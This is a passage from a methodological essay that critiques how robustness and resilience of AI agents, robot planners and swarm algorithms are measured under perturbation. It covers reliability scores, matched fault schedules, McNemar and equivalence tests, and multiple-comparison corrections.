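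Gupta reduces the surface to a single number, the volume under it, which is 0.900 for ReAct and 0.875 for Reflexion. The formula covers severities from 0 to 1, although the experiment stopped at 0.2. Even a fully measured volume would be an average that weights every severity equally, however rarely it occurs. An agent that gets steadily worse can have the same volume as one that works perfectly up to some severity and then collapses, although an operator would treat the two very differently.

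### Twelve measures and an overall score

Rabanser and colleagues combine more kinds of evidence. The final version of their study covers 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, one more than an earlier version. They tested agents built on these models with two benchmarks: 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing, file handling and reasoning in several steps, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that had passed a check for grading errors. Each agent attempted every task five times, and the researchers calculated twelve measures:

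| Group | What the measures compare or count |
|---|---|
| Consistency | outcomes, types of action, order of actions, and resources used across repeated runs |
| Robustness | success with tool faults, with changed data formats and with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score that combines both |
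| Safety | how many tasks are free of rule violations, and how severe the violations are |

Each robustness measure is a ratio to the baseline:

$$R=\min\!\left(\frac{\text{success rate under perturbation}}{\text{baseline success rate}},\,1\right).$$

The ratio doesn't measure how well the agent performs. A fall from 90% to 81% and a fall from 10% to 9% both give 0.9. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the weakest agent succeeds on only 16.7% of tasks but scores 0.92 for robustness. Capping the ratio at 1 hides any improvement under perturbation. It also biases the score slightly downwards, because it lowers chance results above the baseline to 1 but leaves those below it unchanged.

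Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents handled tool faults and format changes well but varied much more with reworded instructions, especially on GAIA. Averaged over the 15 agents in the tracker, the scores are 0.97 for tool faults, 0.95 for format changes and 0.86 for reworded instructions. They find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but have trouble with changes in wording.

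The perturbations were not equally strong, though. Their software injected a fault into 20% of tool calls, but the published code then automatically retries up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees a failure only if all three retries fail, which happens in 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 2% of calls, whereas the rewording affected every task. The fault score is also weighted towards open errors such as timeouts, which make up 90% of the injected faults. Only 10% are incomplete, malformed or empty data. In Gupta's medium setting, half the faults are incomplete, outdated or differently structured data, which an agent may not notice.

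The overall score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. Two of the four consistency measures concern the agent's actions. According to Princeton University's *Methodology* page, the researchers gave outcomes, actions and resources a third of the consistency score each, because weighting the four measures equally would have given actions half the total.

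The top two agents in the tracker score 0.87 and 0.86 overall. The first leads on predictability, 0.84 to 0.80, and the second is slightly ahead on the other two measures. If predictability's weight fell from a third to a quarter, with the remaining weight split equally between the other two measures, the agents would swap places.

The overall score doesn't include baseline success, so an agent that succeeds on 27.6% of tasks ranks above one that succeeds on 52.8% (0.76 against 0.73). Repeated failure also counts in an agent's favour, because outcome consistency is (2p̂ − 1)² for each task, where p̂ is the share of successful runs. Five failures in five runs score 1, and four successes in five score 0.36. In the earlier version, a mistake in the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results.

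The study's main finding is that reliability improved only a little over two years while success rates rose steadily. This may be partly because robustness, which makes up a third of the reliability score, had little room to rise. Twelve of the 15 agents score above 0.9 on robustness, and the lowest score is 0.84. Consistency had more room to rise, since no agent scores above 0.84 on it.

Averaging over the two benchmarks also hides differences between them. On Princeton University's *Agent* page, GPT-5.5 has an overall score of 0.79 and a consistency score of 0.61 on one benchmark, and 0.89 and 0.84 on the other. Because the benchmarks have equal weight, each of the 26 airline tasks counts more than six times as much as a GAIA task.

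In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the choice of measures is partly subjective, and say they fixed the list before running the experiments so that the results could not influence it. They advise companies to build tests around their own work. A company that does so can also take its weights from its own records.

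## Comparing two algorithms fairly

Suppose that closing a corridor lowers algorithm A's success rate from 90% to 80% and algorithm B's from 40% to 33%. Three common ways to measure the loss give conflicting answers about which algorithm coped better. One uses the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the baseline | 90% | 40% |
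| Success with the corridor closed | 80% | 33% |
| Percentage points lost | 10 | 7 |
| Share of successes lost | 11% | 17.5% |
| Odds of success | from 9 to 4 | from 0.67 to 0.49 |
| Fall in the odds | 56% | 26% |

B loses fewer points, A loses a smaller share of its successes, and B's odds fall less.

### Which scale answers which question

The drop in percentage points measures how many more deliveries fail. In 1,000 attempts, closing the corridor causes 100 more failures for A and 70 more for B, so points are the right scale if every failed delivery is equally bad. The share of successful deliveries lost is more useful to an operator who has to keep up output by sending more robots. To complete as many deliveries as before, A's operator needs 12.5% more runs and B's needs 21% more.

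Comparing odds allows for the limited room at either end of the scale, since an algorithm that starts at 5% can't lose more than 5 points. On the earlier logistic curve relating success to severity, the same added difficulty multiplies the odds by the same factor at every baseline. If the closed corridor had multiplied A's odds by B's factor of 0.74, A would have fallen only to 87%. This suggests that A is more sensitive to the closure, if the logistic curve is right. Two success rates per algorithm aren't enough to check that. The difference in sensitivity may matter to a researcher studying it, but probably not to an operator.

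Any measure of loss should be reported with the success rates, because an algorithm that never succeeds loses no points. Most people choosing between these two algorithms should take A, because it succeeds in 80% of the perturbed trials and B in only 33%. Rabanser and colleagues, who use the share, call their way of separating reliability from capability a subjective choice and say it may work better in some settings than in others. The experimenter should pick the scale before seeing the results, because with figures like these the choice of scale can make either algorithm look better.

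### A fault that affected only one planner

A comparison can also be unfair because the perturbation affects only one of the algorithms. *Alpha* (Joy, 2026) compared two planners for a simulated robot arm that has to pick up a red block and put it in a marked zone: the language model Llama 3 and a script that calculates the standard movements. Each planner ran 75 trials with the same random seeds, so each trial of one had a counterpart with the same block position and fault settings.

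| Condition | Trials per planner | Script succeeded | Language model succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Delayed position readings | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Slipping grip | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Targets shifted out of reach | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Delay and slipping together | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Corrupted plan | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 75 | 48 | 33 |

The language model writes its plan as text. The fault corrupts that text by deleting required fields or breaking the syntax, so a validity check rejects the plan and the arm doesn't move. The script passes its plan as program objects, which bypass the corrupted channel. Excluding the 15 trials with this fault, each planner succeeded in 33 of 60.

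### McNemar's test

Matched trials call for a test that uses the pairs. Joy's 75 pairs divide like this:

| | Language model succeeded | Language model failed |
|---|---|---|
| Script succeeded | 33 | 15 |
| Script failed | 0 | 27 |

The 60 pairs in which both planners had the same result don't favour either one. If the planners were equally good, each of the other 15 pairs would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how unlikely the observed split would then be. If b pairs favour the script and c favour the language model,

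$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}=\frac{15-0}{\sqrt{15}}\approx 3.9,$$

and a z beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. The exact chance that 15 coin tosses all fall the same way is 2 × (½)¹⁵, or about 1 in 16,000.

An ordinary test that ignored the pairing and compared 64% with 44% would give a z of only about 2.5. Pairing helps because it removes the variation that both algorithms share, such as an awkward block position. It also reduces the number of trials needed. Telling 80% from 70% took about 290 separate trials of each algorithm, but about 140 matched pairs are enough if the outcomes differ in 18% of pairs (14% favouring the better algorithm and 4% favouring the other).

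The test has several versions, which can give different answers when few pairs disagree. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions in 9,595 scenarios. They advise against the exact version and the continuity-corrected one that Joy used, because both miss too many real differences. They recommend the mid-p version, which takes the exact p-value and subtracts the probability of the observed split. For a 7-to-1 split, the exact p-value is 0.070 and the mid-p value is 0.039. In *Alpha*, every version gives a p-value below 0.001.

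We can infer little from that tiny value, because the design determined the result of the 15 corrupted trials in advance, and they all repeat the same fact about the interface.

### Whether to leave those trials out

Someone choosing a system to install should keep the corrupted trials in the comparison, because an algorithm is the whole decision procedure, and the language model's includes its text interface. But the overall gap of 20 points is equal to the share of trials with corruption, 15 out of 75. With 30 corrupted trials and the same 60 others, the gap would have been 33 points. If corruption affects 1% of runs in actual use, the gap will be one point.

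A comparison of how well the planners cope with physical faults should leave them out, as Joy does for the main conclusion. It would be more informative to corrupt the script's plan too, for instance by deleting a field from its program object, or to let the language model write a new plan after a rejection.

The other 60 pairs could hardly have revealed a reasoning deficit in the language model under physical faults, though Joy concludes from them that it has none. The delay shifted the block's reported position by 2.5 cm, which the gripper tolerates, so every delayed trial succeeded. The shifted targets were out of reach, so all of those trials failed. The shared seed decided when the grip slipped, and neither planner had a routine for picking the block up again. The 60 pairs do show that the language model can plan this one simple task. The two planners still behaved differently. With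 a medium shift of the targets, the language model left the block 32 cm from the centre of the zone and the script left it 22 cm away, but both count as failures.

It is also odd that the language model failed all ten trials at the low and medium corruption settings, where the planned chances of corruption were 46% and 73%. If the software had drawn once per trial, it would have corrupted all ten only about 0.4% of the time. Joy had already fixed a similar error in the slipping fault, where repeated draws made a slip certain, so the logs of the corruption trials are worth checking for it too.

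### Matched fault schedules

Matching the fault schedule means giving both algorithms the same faults at the same points. The experimenter draws a list of faults before the runs (for example, "in task 17, the second call to the calendar fails") and uses that list for every algorithm. If the faults and the rest of the simulation share one stream of random numbers, a single extra action by one algorithm changes every later draw. A separate stream for the faults prevents this.

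The draw also must not depend on which algorithm is running. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) compares five ways of controlling a tool-using agent on 100 artificial tasks. It describes the fault schedules as matched, but the seed for each fault depends on the method as well as the task and step, so two methods can get different faults at the same step of the same task.

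Their results suggest that this happened. In one experiment, the tools sometimes returned wrong but plausible answers, which five of the six variants could not detect. The same faults should have produced about the same error rate in all five, but the rates ranged from 13.2% to 17.6%. A simple check is to run one algorithm twice under different names. In a deterministic simulation with a matched schedule, every pair of results should agree.

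### Ten models on two benchmarks

*AgentPerturb*, published in October 2026, compares ten language models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents contains tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon contains long tasks that use several software applications, and each is graded pass or fail.

The researchers altered one of four targets: the user's request, the written procedure, the context carried over from earlier conversation, or the description of the tools. They removed needed information from the target, added irrelevant information to it, or made part of it incorrect. Each task had one version for each of the twelve combinations of target and change, so every model had 25 baseline runs and 300 perturbed runs per benchmark.

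| Model | APEX-Agents: baseline → perturbed | Share lost | Toolathlon: baseline → perturbed | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 → 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 → 28.3 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 → 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 → 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 → 23.0 | 28.1% |
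| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 → 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 → 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 → 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 → 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 → 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 → 7.1 | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 → 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 → 7.1 | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 → 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 → 18.7 | 22.1% |
| Average | 70.3 → 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 → 18.4 | 26.4% |

The models lost a larger share of their score on Toolathlon, but more than twice as many points on APEX-Agents (15.3 against 6.6). The 26.4% is the fall in the average score. The average of the ten models' individual percentage losses is 29.9%.

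A comparison has to report the plain score as well as the loss. For example, Kimi-K3 lost the smallest share of its score on APEX-Agents, but its score under perturbation ranked only eighth of the ten.

The models' rankings by share of score lost were almost unrelated on the two benchmarks, with a rank correlation of about 0.05 (1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones). Their rankings by plain score under perturbation were much more similar, with a correlation of nearly 0.6. One likely reason is that a loss is calculated from two scores and so combines the chance errors of both.

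The most harmful perturbations also differed between the benchmarks, although only five models had the detailed scores needed for this comparison. On APEX-Agents, changes to the procedure and irrelevant information did the most damage. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more damage than any other perturbation, even though the agent could have asked a simulated user for it. *AgentPerturb* also concludes that the target of a change matters more than its type, but the evidence for this is thin. The correlation across tasks between the harm from two perturbations averaged 0.45 if they shared a target and 0.37 if they shared a type, and the 95% interval for the difference extends down to zero.

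For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, the researchers also counted tokens. Perturbation raised the average number of tokens per successful run by 73% and cut the number of successes per million tokens by 44%. The median successful run used about as many tokens as before, so the increase came from a few very long runs. Those runs matter to an operator who pays for tokens, but because the 73% rise depends on so few of them, a repeat of the experiment could give a quite different figure.

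The researchers also read all 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a task it had passed in the baseline. In 27 of them, the model's output never mentioned a possible problem. Ten of the 30 runs came from APEX-Agents, where the model's score fell by 41 points. Ten failures in 300 runs can account for only about three of those points, so most of the fall must come from lost partial credit or from failures that the review didn't cover.

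### How much 25 tasks can support

All ten models scored lower under perturbation on both benchmarks, which is fairly strong evidence that these perturbations lower performance on these tasks. The evidence for differences between models is much weaker. Qwen3.8-Max passed three of the 25 Toolathlon tasks in the baseline, and its loss was 40.8%. With the same perturbed score, its loss would have been 11% if it had passed two baseline tasks and 56% if it had passed four.

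The 300 perturbed runs provide only about as much information as 35 independent runs, because the results cluster strongly by task. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed seven Toolathlon tasks in the baseline and failed 20 of the 84 perturbed runs of those tasks. That leaves about 64 successes, which is nearly its entire total under perturbation, so the other 18 tasks produced almost no successes in 216 runs.

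Each combination of model, target and type has only 25 pairs. With the mid-p version of McNemar's test, the smallest drop that can be significant is 20 points, which occurs when the model passes in the baseline and fails under perturbation in five pairs, and the reverse happens in none. Three of the models passed at most four Toolathlon tasks in the baseline, so even if a perturbation had made them fail every task, the drop would not have been statistically significant.

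The experimenter needs even more pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Averaging over a range of settings, Fagerland and colleagues found that this takes 24 pairs for a difference of 35 points, 43 for 25 points and 104 for 15 points. They warn against planning a study from these averages, but as a rough guide, 25 tasks give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 35 points.

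The same caution applies to a finding about Hunyuan-3-High. Rewriting a tool's description lowered its success rate by 21.1 points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5.3. These are net losses of four successes and one success out of 19, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The study used the 25 of Toolathlon's 79 tasks for which all runs finished within the computing budget. Tasks on which perturbations sent agents into long loops were less likely to qualify, so the true losses may be larger than those measured.

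### Different clocks and budgets

In *Quantification and Analysis of the Resilience of Two Swarm Intelligent Algorithms* (2017), Varughese, Thenius and colleagues simulated groups of robots that travel to a goal while signalling to their neighbours. They made a growing share of the signals fail, with 100 runs at each failure rate. The group always reached the goal with up to 70% of signals failing when it used the FSTaxis algorithm, but only up to 5% when it used an older algorithm, swarmtaxis.

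Each algorithm's time limit was ten times its usual travel time, which gave FSTaxis 20,000 steps and swarmtaxis 100,000. Efficiencies measured against such different limits can't be compared directly. Separate limits are reasonable for measuring how much each algorithm slows down relative to its own baseline, but comparing how long the robots take to arrive requires the same limit for both. The longer limit favored swarmtaxis, which still did worse, so the difference in limits can't explain the result.

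A time limit can also be unfair because it counts the speed of each provider's servers as part of the model's performance. *AgentPerturb*, for example, stopped each APEX-Agents run after 30 minutes.

Equal budgets are hard to define. Suresh Babu and Agrawal gave three methods the same number of recovery attempts, but their own method, self-healing, diagnoses a fault before choosing a remedy, while the other two simply retry or make a new plan.

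| Method | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts | 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-healing | 94.0% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 100% |
| New plan | 88.2% | 94.3% | 97.8% | 99.3% |
| Retry | 85.3% | 93.8% | 96.7% | 99.2% |

With one attempt allowed, self-healing used an average of 3.13 calls per task (to tools, the planner or a checker) and retrying used 2.15. A second retry, needed only when the first fails, raises retrying's success rate to 93.8%, almost equal to self-healing's. If the methods were compared at equal numbers of calls instead of equal numbers of attempts, most of self-healing's lead of almost nine points might disappear. Plotting success against total calls for each method would show whether it does.

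### Unequal preparation

An algorithm has an advantage if its designers prepared it for the perturbations in the test. Suresh Babu and Agrawal wrote remedies for particular kinds of fault, and all seven kinds they injected were ones they had written remedies for. Retrying had no such preparation. The comparison supports the claim that diagnosis helps with known faults, but not that it helps with new ones. They also tried three of the methods with a live language model, but all three succeeded in all 30 of their runs, so that test didn't show which was better.

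The experimenter can remove this advantage by preparing both algorithms for the same faults, or by testing both on families of faults that neither design team has seen. If neither is possible, the report should list the faults each algorithm encountered during design or training. *AgentPerturb* has a smaller version of this problem, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the ten models tested, helped construct the perturbations. That model had the second-smallest loss on APEX-Agents, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from the same family, had the largest, so there is no sign that the whole family benefited.

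Researchers who test their own algorithm against somebody else's often tune the two unequally. Varughese and colleagues, for example, compared their algorithm, FSTaxis, with the original version of swarmtaxis, in which a robot turns back as soon as it detects fewer neighbours than the full group, so one lost signal can reverse it. Later versions relax this rule. Varughese and colleagues left them out because those versions need longer messages, which is a fair reason for underwater robots. They also expect a relaxed rule to help only slightly, but trying a few thresholds would have tested that. A good default is to give each algorithm the same number of tuning runs, on perturbations that won't appear in the final test, and ideally to have someone who knows the rival algorithm well tune it.

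### Many comparisons at once

Ten models make 45 pairs, so comparing every pair under each of 12 perturbations on two benchmarks takes 1,080 tests. If no real differences existed, up to about 54 of those tests would still come out significant at the 5% level. *AgentPerturb* doesn't run all of them, but it does compare run lengths 28 times. Two of these comparisons came out significant, and the paper rightly warns that neither is strong evidence. With 28 independent comparisons and no real effects, two or more would be significant about 41% of the time.

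The simplest remedy is to name one main comparison before the trials and present the rest as leads for later study. If several comparisons matter equally, the experimenter can use Holm's method. They sort the m p-values from smallest to largest, compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stop at the first p-value above its threshold. With p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04, only the first difference is statistically significant, because 0.01 is below 0.0167 but 0.03 is above 0.025, and the procedure stops there.

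This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, but small experiments rarely have enough data for it. With 45 pairs of models and 25 matched tasks, the smallest gap that could pass the first step is 40 points, which occurs when two models' results differ on ten tasks and the same model does better on all ten.

### Why "no significant drop" doesn't show resilience

Suppose algorithms A and B from the start of this section each had 200 baseline trials and 200 with the corridor closed. A's fall from 90% to 80% is statistically significant and B's fall from 40% to 33% is not, but this doesn't mean that the closure harmed only A. The 95% interval for B's change runs from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 16, so B may have lost more than A. The two losses differ by 3 points, with a margin of error of about 12, so the data don't show which algorithm lost more.

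*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the general mistake of concluding from a nonsignificant result that there is no effect. In resilience experiments, this mistake gives experimenters an incentive to run fewer trials, because a drop is then less likely to be significant.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof the other way round. Before the trials, the experimenter sets a margin, the largest change that would not matter in practice. The algorithm passes if the whole 90% interval for the change lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end. For resilience only a drop matters, so it is enough that the upper end of the interval for the drop stays below the margin. Here are four invented results with a margin of 5 points:

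| Trials in each condition | Baseline → perturbed | 90% interval for the drop, in points | Significant drop? | Shown to be under 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 80% → 68% | −8 to 32 | no | no |
| 200 | 90% → 80% | 4 to 16 | yes | no |
| 400 | 90% → 89.5% | −3 to 4 | no | yes |
| 2,000 | 90% → 88% | 0.4 to 3.6 | yes | yes |

The experiment with 25 trials is inconclusive, though a careless writer would call the algorithm resilient. The experiment with 2,000 trials shows a real drop that is too small to matter. *Combining difference and equivalence test results in spatial maps* reports both kinds of test together, with margins fixed in advance.

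The margin should depend on the success rate the job needs. If the baseline is 90% and the job needs 85%, a margin of 5 points makes sense. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, which deals with medical machine-learning models, uses a ratio of risks between 0.80 and 1.25. Applied to success rates, that margin would let an agent fall from 90% to just above 72% and still count as unchanged, which is too large a drop for most robots. Someone who only needs to know whether the success rate stays above θ can skip the margin and check whether the lower confidence limit of the perturbed success rate is above θ.

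Showing equivalence takes many trials. If the true success rate is 90% with and without the perturbation, an experiment needs about 445 trials in each condition to have an 80% chance of showing that any drop is under 5 percentage points. It needs about 110 in each to show that any drop is under 10 points with the same probability.

A claim that two algorithms are equally resilient needs the same kind of evidence. Joy reports a p-value of 1.00 for the 60 pairs without corrupted plans, because the planners never disagreed. If those pairs had been independent, no disagreements in 60 would have limited the true share of disagreements to about 5%, which would have supported equivalence within 5 points. But in each group of five trials with shifted targets, a given planner left the block in the same place to the millimetre every time, so those 15 pairs amount to only three different tests.

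## A full example: robot groups that lose members

We can check both Leaf and Adams's short 2022 paper and the longer 2023 study by Leaf and colleagues in this way. In both, simulated groups of robots had to agree on the best of several sites, and the researchers removed up to half of the robots partway through. The short paper includes details that the longer one leaves out.

### The task and the two algorithms

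The agent here is the whole group. Its robots start at a hub with four sites around it, at distances of 250, 300, 350 and 400 metres. The sites are worth 60, 70, 80 and 90, and the group succeeds if it chooses the one worth 90. The robots don't know where the sites are. They travel 2.78 metres per one-second step, notice a site only within 12.8 metres, and can talk to each other only at the hub. A robot commits to a site when at least 75% of the last fifteen votes it received (twelve or more) support that site.

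Both algorithms imitate honeybees looking for a nest. A robot that favours a site flies out to check it, returns to the hub, and tries to recruit undecided robots. It can also inhibit a robot that favours another site, which makes that robot undecided again. Supporters of better sites recruit and inhibit more often, so support for the best site should grow fastest.

In the core algorithm, a model by Reina and colleagues, distance interferes with this. Searching robots find near sites sooner. Supporters of a near site also return to the hub more often, because a round trip to a site 250 metres away takes about 180 steps, compared with 288 for one at 400 metres. Leaf and colleagues give an example with three robots. Robot B returns from a near site worth 80 and recruits robot A, which leaves to inspect it. When robot C returns to report a distant site worth 90, A has already left, so two of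 the three robots favour the worse site.

The extended algorithm makes robots that return from a near site wait at the hub before they recruit. It also makes supporters of distant sites recruit and inhibit more often. Cody, Roundtree and Adams (2020), in *Human-Collective Collaborative Site Selection*, give the probability of being recruited to site i as

$$P_i=\frac{d_i}{d_{\min}}\cdot v_i\cdot\frac{N_i}{N},$$

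where dᵢ is the distance to the site, d_min the shortest distance to any site, vᵢ the site's value on a scale up to 1, and Nᵢ/N the share of robots that support it. The core algorithm uses the same formula without the first fraction. A site at 400 metres therefore gets 1.6 times the recruiting rate of an equally good and equally popular site at 250 metres, which is also the ratio of the two travel times.

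Cody and colleagues had already compared the two algorithms without removing any robots, using groups of 200 simulated drones. When the best site was near, the core algorithm chose it in 70% of decisions and the extended one in 77%. When it was far, the figures were 7% and 64%. The extended algorithm was slower, taking 4.2 minutes compared with 2.2 for the core algorithm when the best site was near, and 5.8 compared with 3.2 when it was far.

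### The design

Leaf and colleagues kept the four positions fixed and moved the values around:

| Layout | 250 m | 300 m | 350 m | 400 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | **90** | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Easy | 60 | **90** | 80 | 70 |
| Intermediate | 70 | 60 | **90** | 80 |
| Hardest | 80 | 70 | 60 | **90** |

They used groups of 50, 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 robots. They removed a random 25% or 50% of the group once 15%, 35% or 60% of the robots favoured the same site. With the baseline, that makes seven conditions for each layout and group size, or 168 cells for each algorithm. As before, the time limit was 25,000 steps, the deadline was 7,200 steps (two hours) and the threshold was 50%.

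Leaf and Adams ran 50 trials in each cell, with a limit of 100,000 steps. The later paper doesn't state its number of trials, but its baseline results are consistent with 50 per cell. With 50 trials, each success adds 2 percentage points to the success rate, so the difference between two algorithms must be an even number of points, and all 24 baseline differences are even. If every cell had 50 trials, the whole study had 16,800 trials.

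### Which algorithm was more powerful

On the hardest layout, the core algorithm's power ranged from 0% to 8%, and the extended algorithm's from 46% to 86%. On the intermediate layout, the core algorithm's power never exceeded 25%, while the extended algorithm's ranged from 50% to 86%. The extended algorithm did better with more robots on every layout, but the core algorithm did not on the hardest one, where its power was zero in the larger groups. A likely reason is that chance sometimes lets the distant site win in a small group, but in a large group the near site's head start almost always decides the outcome.

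On the easiest layout, the core algorithm led at baseline by 18, 14, 20, 6 and 6 points, in order of group size, and trailed by 2 points in the largest group. For the smallest groups, success rates were far enough from 0 and 100% that the margin of error on a gap between two sets of 50 trials is about 18 points. An 18-point gap is therefore borderline, and even if the algorithms were equally good, we would expect about one of the table's 24 baseline gaps to be that large by chance.

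Pooling the six group sizes gives a firmer answer. Here are the average gaps, calculated as the extended algorithm's power minus the core algorithm's, with rough 95% margins that assume 50 independent trials per cell:

| Layout | Baseline | After losing robots |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | −10 ± 6 | −9 ± 3 |
| Easy | 5 ± 7 | 6 ± 3 |
| Intermediate | 58 ± 6 | 56 ± 3 |
| Hardest | 67 ± 6 | 67 ± 3 |

The core algorithm's lead on the easiest layout is real, at least on average. It seems to come mostly from groups of up to 200 robots, where it averages 17 points, compared with 3 points in larger groups. This split was found only after looking at the results, so it needs to be tested in new trials. The gaps on the two harder layouts are clear even in single cells, where the smallest is 32 points.

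Leaf and Adams predicted that the extended algorithm would be at least as accurate as the core one after losing robots. They report that the results supported this, but their figures for the easiest layout don't support it. With 100 robots at the start, the core algorithm chose the best site in 82% of trials after the loss and the extended one in 68%.

The right-hand column of the table above averages the gaps after removal that Leaf and colleagues report by timing. They also report the gaps by the share of robots removed. Both sets summarise the same six cells for each layout and group size, so if they were plain averages they would imply the same total. For 50 robots on the easiest layout, they imply totals of −68 and −42 points. Medians would explain the mismatch. They would also explain why all 48 gaps in the set by share removed are even, since each would be based on the middle one of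 three cells with 50 trials. The table uses the set by timing because each of its figures combines only two cells, and the median of two numbers is also their average.

The choice between the algorithms depends mainly on how often the best site will be the nearest one. If every mission resembled either the easiest or the hardest layout, more than 87% would have to resemble the easiest for the core algorithm to have the higher average power. Leaf and colleagues are right to prefer the extended algorithm when difficulty varies and there are two hours to decide.

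### Is an algorithm that almost always fails resilient?

The gaps between the two algorithms hardly changed when robots disappeared, which suggests that the loss affected both about equally. Both could still have become worse by the same amount, so checking whether the loss did harm requires comparing each algorithm with its own baseline.

Leaf and Adams do this for groups of 100, 300 and 500 robots. The core algorithm's power fell by 0 to 7 points on the easiest layout, rose by 1 to 7 points on the easy one, and rose by 0 to 3 points on the hardest. The extended algorithm's power fell by 4 points on the easiest layout at every group size and changed by −3 to +5 points on the other two. Leaf and Adams call both algorithms resilient because these changes are small.

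That conflicts with the later paper's definition, which requires only that success reach θ. With θ at 50%, the core algorithm isn't resilient on the intermediate or hardest layout at any group size. It isn't competent there either, since it misses the threshold with all its robots present. The extended algorithm reaches 50% in most cells. One exception is groups of 50 on the hardest layout that lost robots at 35% agreement.

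Both papers warn that a resilient algorithm does not necessarily perform well. The warning makes sense only if "resilient" means "little changed from the baseline", and in that sense it is correct and important. But the core algorithm's result on the hardest layout is weak evidence even for that kind of resilience, because the algorithm had at most 8 points to lose. In the larger groups it had none to lose, so its score would have stayed at zero even if every robot's sensor readings had been replaced with random numbers. The experiment therefore could not distinguish resilience from fragility there.

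The results for the extended algorithm are more informative, because it succeeded often enough for a drop to be detectable, but they are imprecise. At success rates of 70 to 80%, a baseline of 50 trials alone has a margin of error of 11 to 13 points, so a measured change of −4 points is compatible with no change or with a loss of more than 10 points. Showing that the loss was small would require an equivalence test with many more trials.

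How badly the core algorithm fails also depends on what counts as success. On the hardest layout, the nearest site is worth 80, and the core algorithm probably chose it most of the time. Someone looking for a good place to land might accept a site worth 80 instead of 90, especially if the robots chose it sooner. If the goal were to choose a site worth at least 80, the core algorithm might succeed in nearly every trial on that layout. Its success rate would then have plenty of room to fall when robots were removed, so removing them would test its resilience. The papers don't report how often the robots chose each site, so we can't check this from their results.

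### What the efficiency table shows

Leaf and colleagues compare the two algorithms' efficiency by the difference between their times to reach θ. Where the core algorithm never reached 50%, they print the extended algorithm's time instead. Two such entries, from the baseline for the hardest layout, are 5,946 steps for 100 robots and 3,599 for 500. A larger difference means a larger advantage for the extended algorithm, but a larger number in these entries means that the extended algorithm took longer.

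The paper's own rule of setting t_sat to Tmax when an algorithm never reaches θ would avoid this. The table below gives the gap for 500 robots on the hardest layout under three conventions:

| Convention | Calculation | Gap in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Print the extended algorithm's own time | 3,599 | 3,599 |
| Set the core algorithm's time to the trial limit | 25,000 − 3,599 | 21,401 |
| Set it to the deadline for power | 7,200 − 3,599 | 3,601 |

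The first and third figures agree only by coincidence. For 100 robots, they would be 5,946 and 1,254. None of the three figures measures how much faster the extended algorithm is, because there is no recorded time for the core algorithm to compare it with. The clearest entry would be "3,599 steps; core algorithm not there by 25,000".

The times are also in doubt. Leaf and colleagues measure decision time as the number of steps until the group reaches a quorum, and state that this equals t_sat. But a group can reach a quorum for the wrong site. Suppose that in ten trials, four groups choose a wrong site at step 1,000 and the other six choose the best one at steps 2,000, 2,500, 3,000, 3,500, 4,000 and 6,000. The average decision time is 2,500 steps. With θ at 50%, t_sat is step 4,000, when the fifth group chooses correctly. Quick mistakes lower the average decision time but not t_sat. The paper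 doesn't explain how it combined the times of single trials, so it is hard to know which quantity the table contains.

With 50 robots on the easy layout, the table has no value for the baseline, because neither algorithm reached 50% success, but it has one after the group lost robots at 15% or 35% agreement. Losing robots probably didn't help. Both algorithms were close to 50%, and with 50 trials, one more success can turn a missing value into a time. On the easiest layout, the entry for 50 robots rises from −16 steps in the baseline to between 972 and 1,511 after removal, while the entries for 200 robots or more stay between about 1,300 and 1,600. Times to reach a threshold are unstable when the success curve is nearly flat around it, as it may well be in such small groups.

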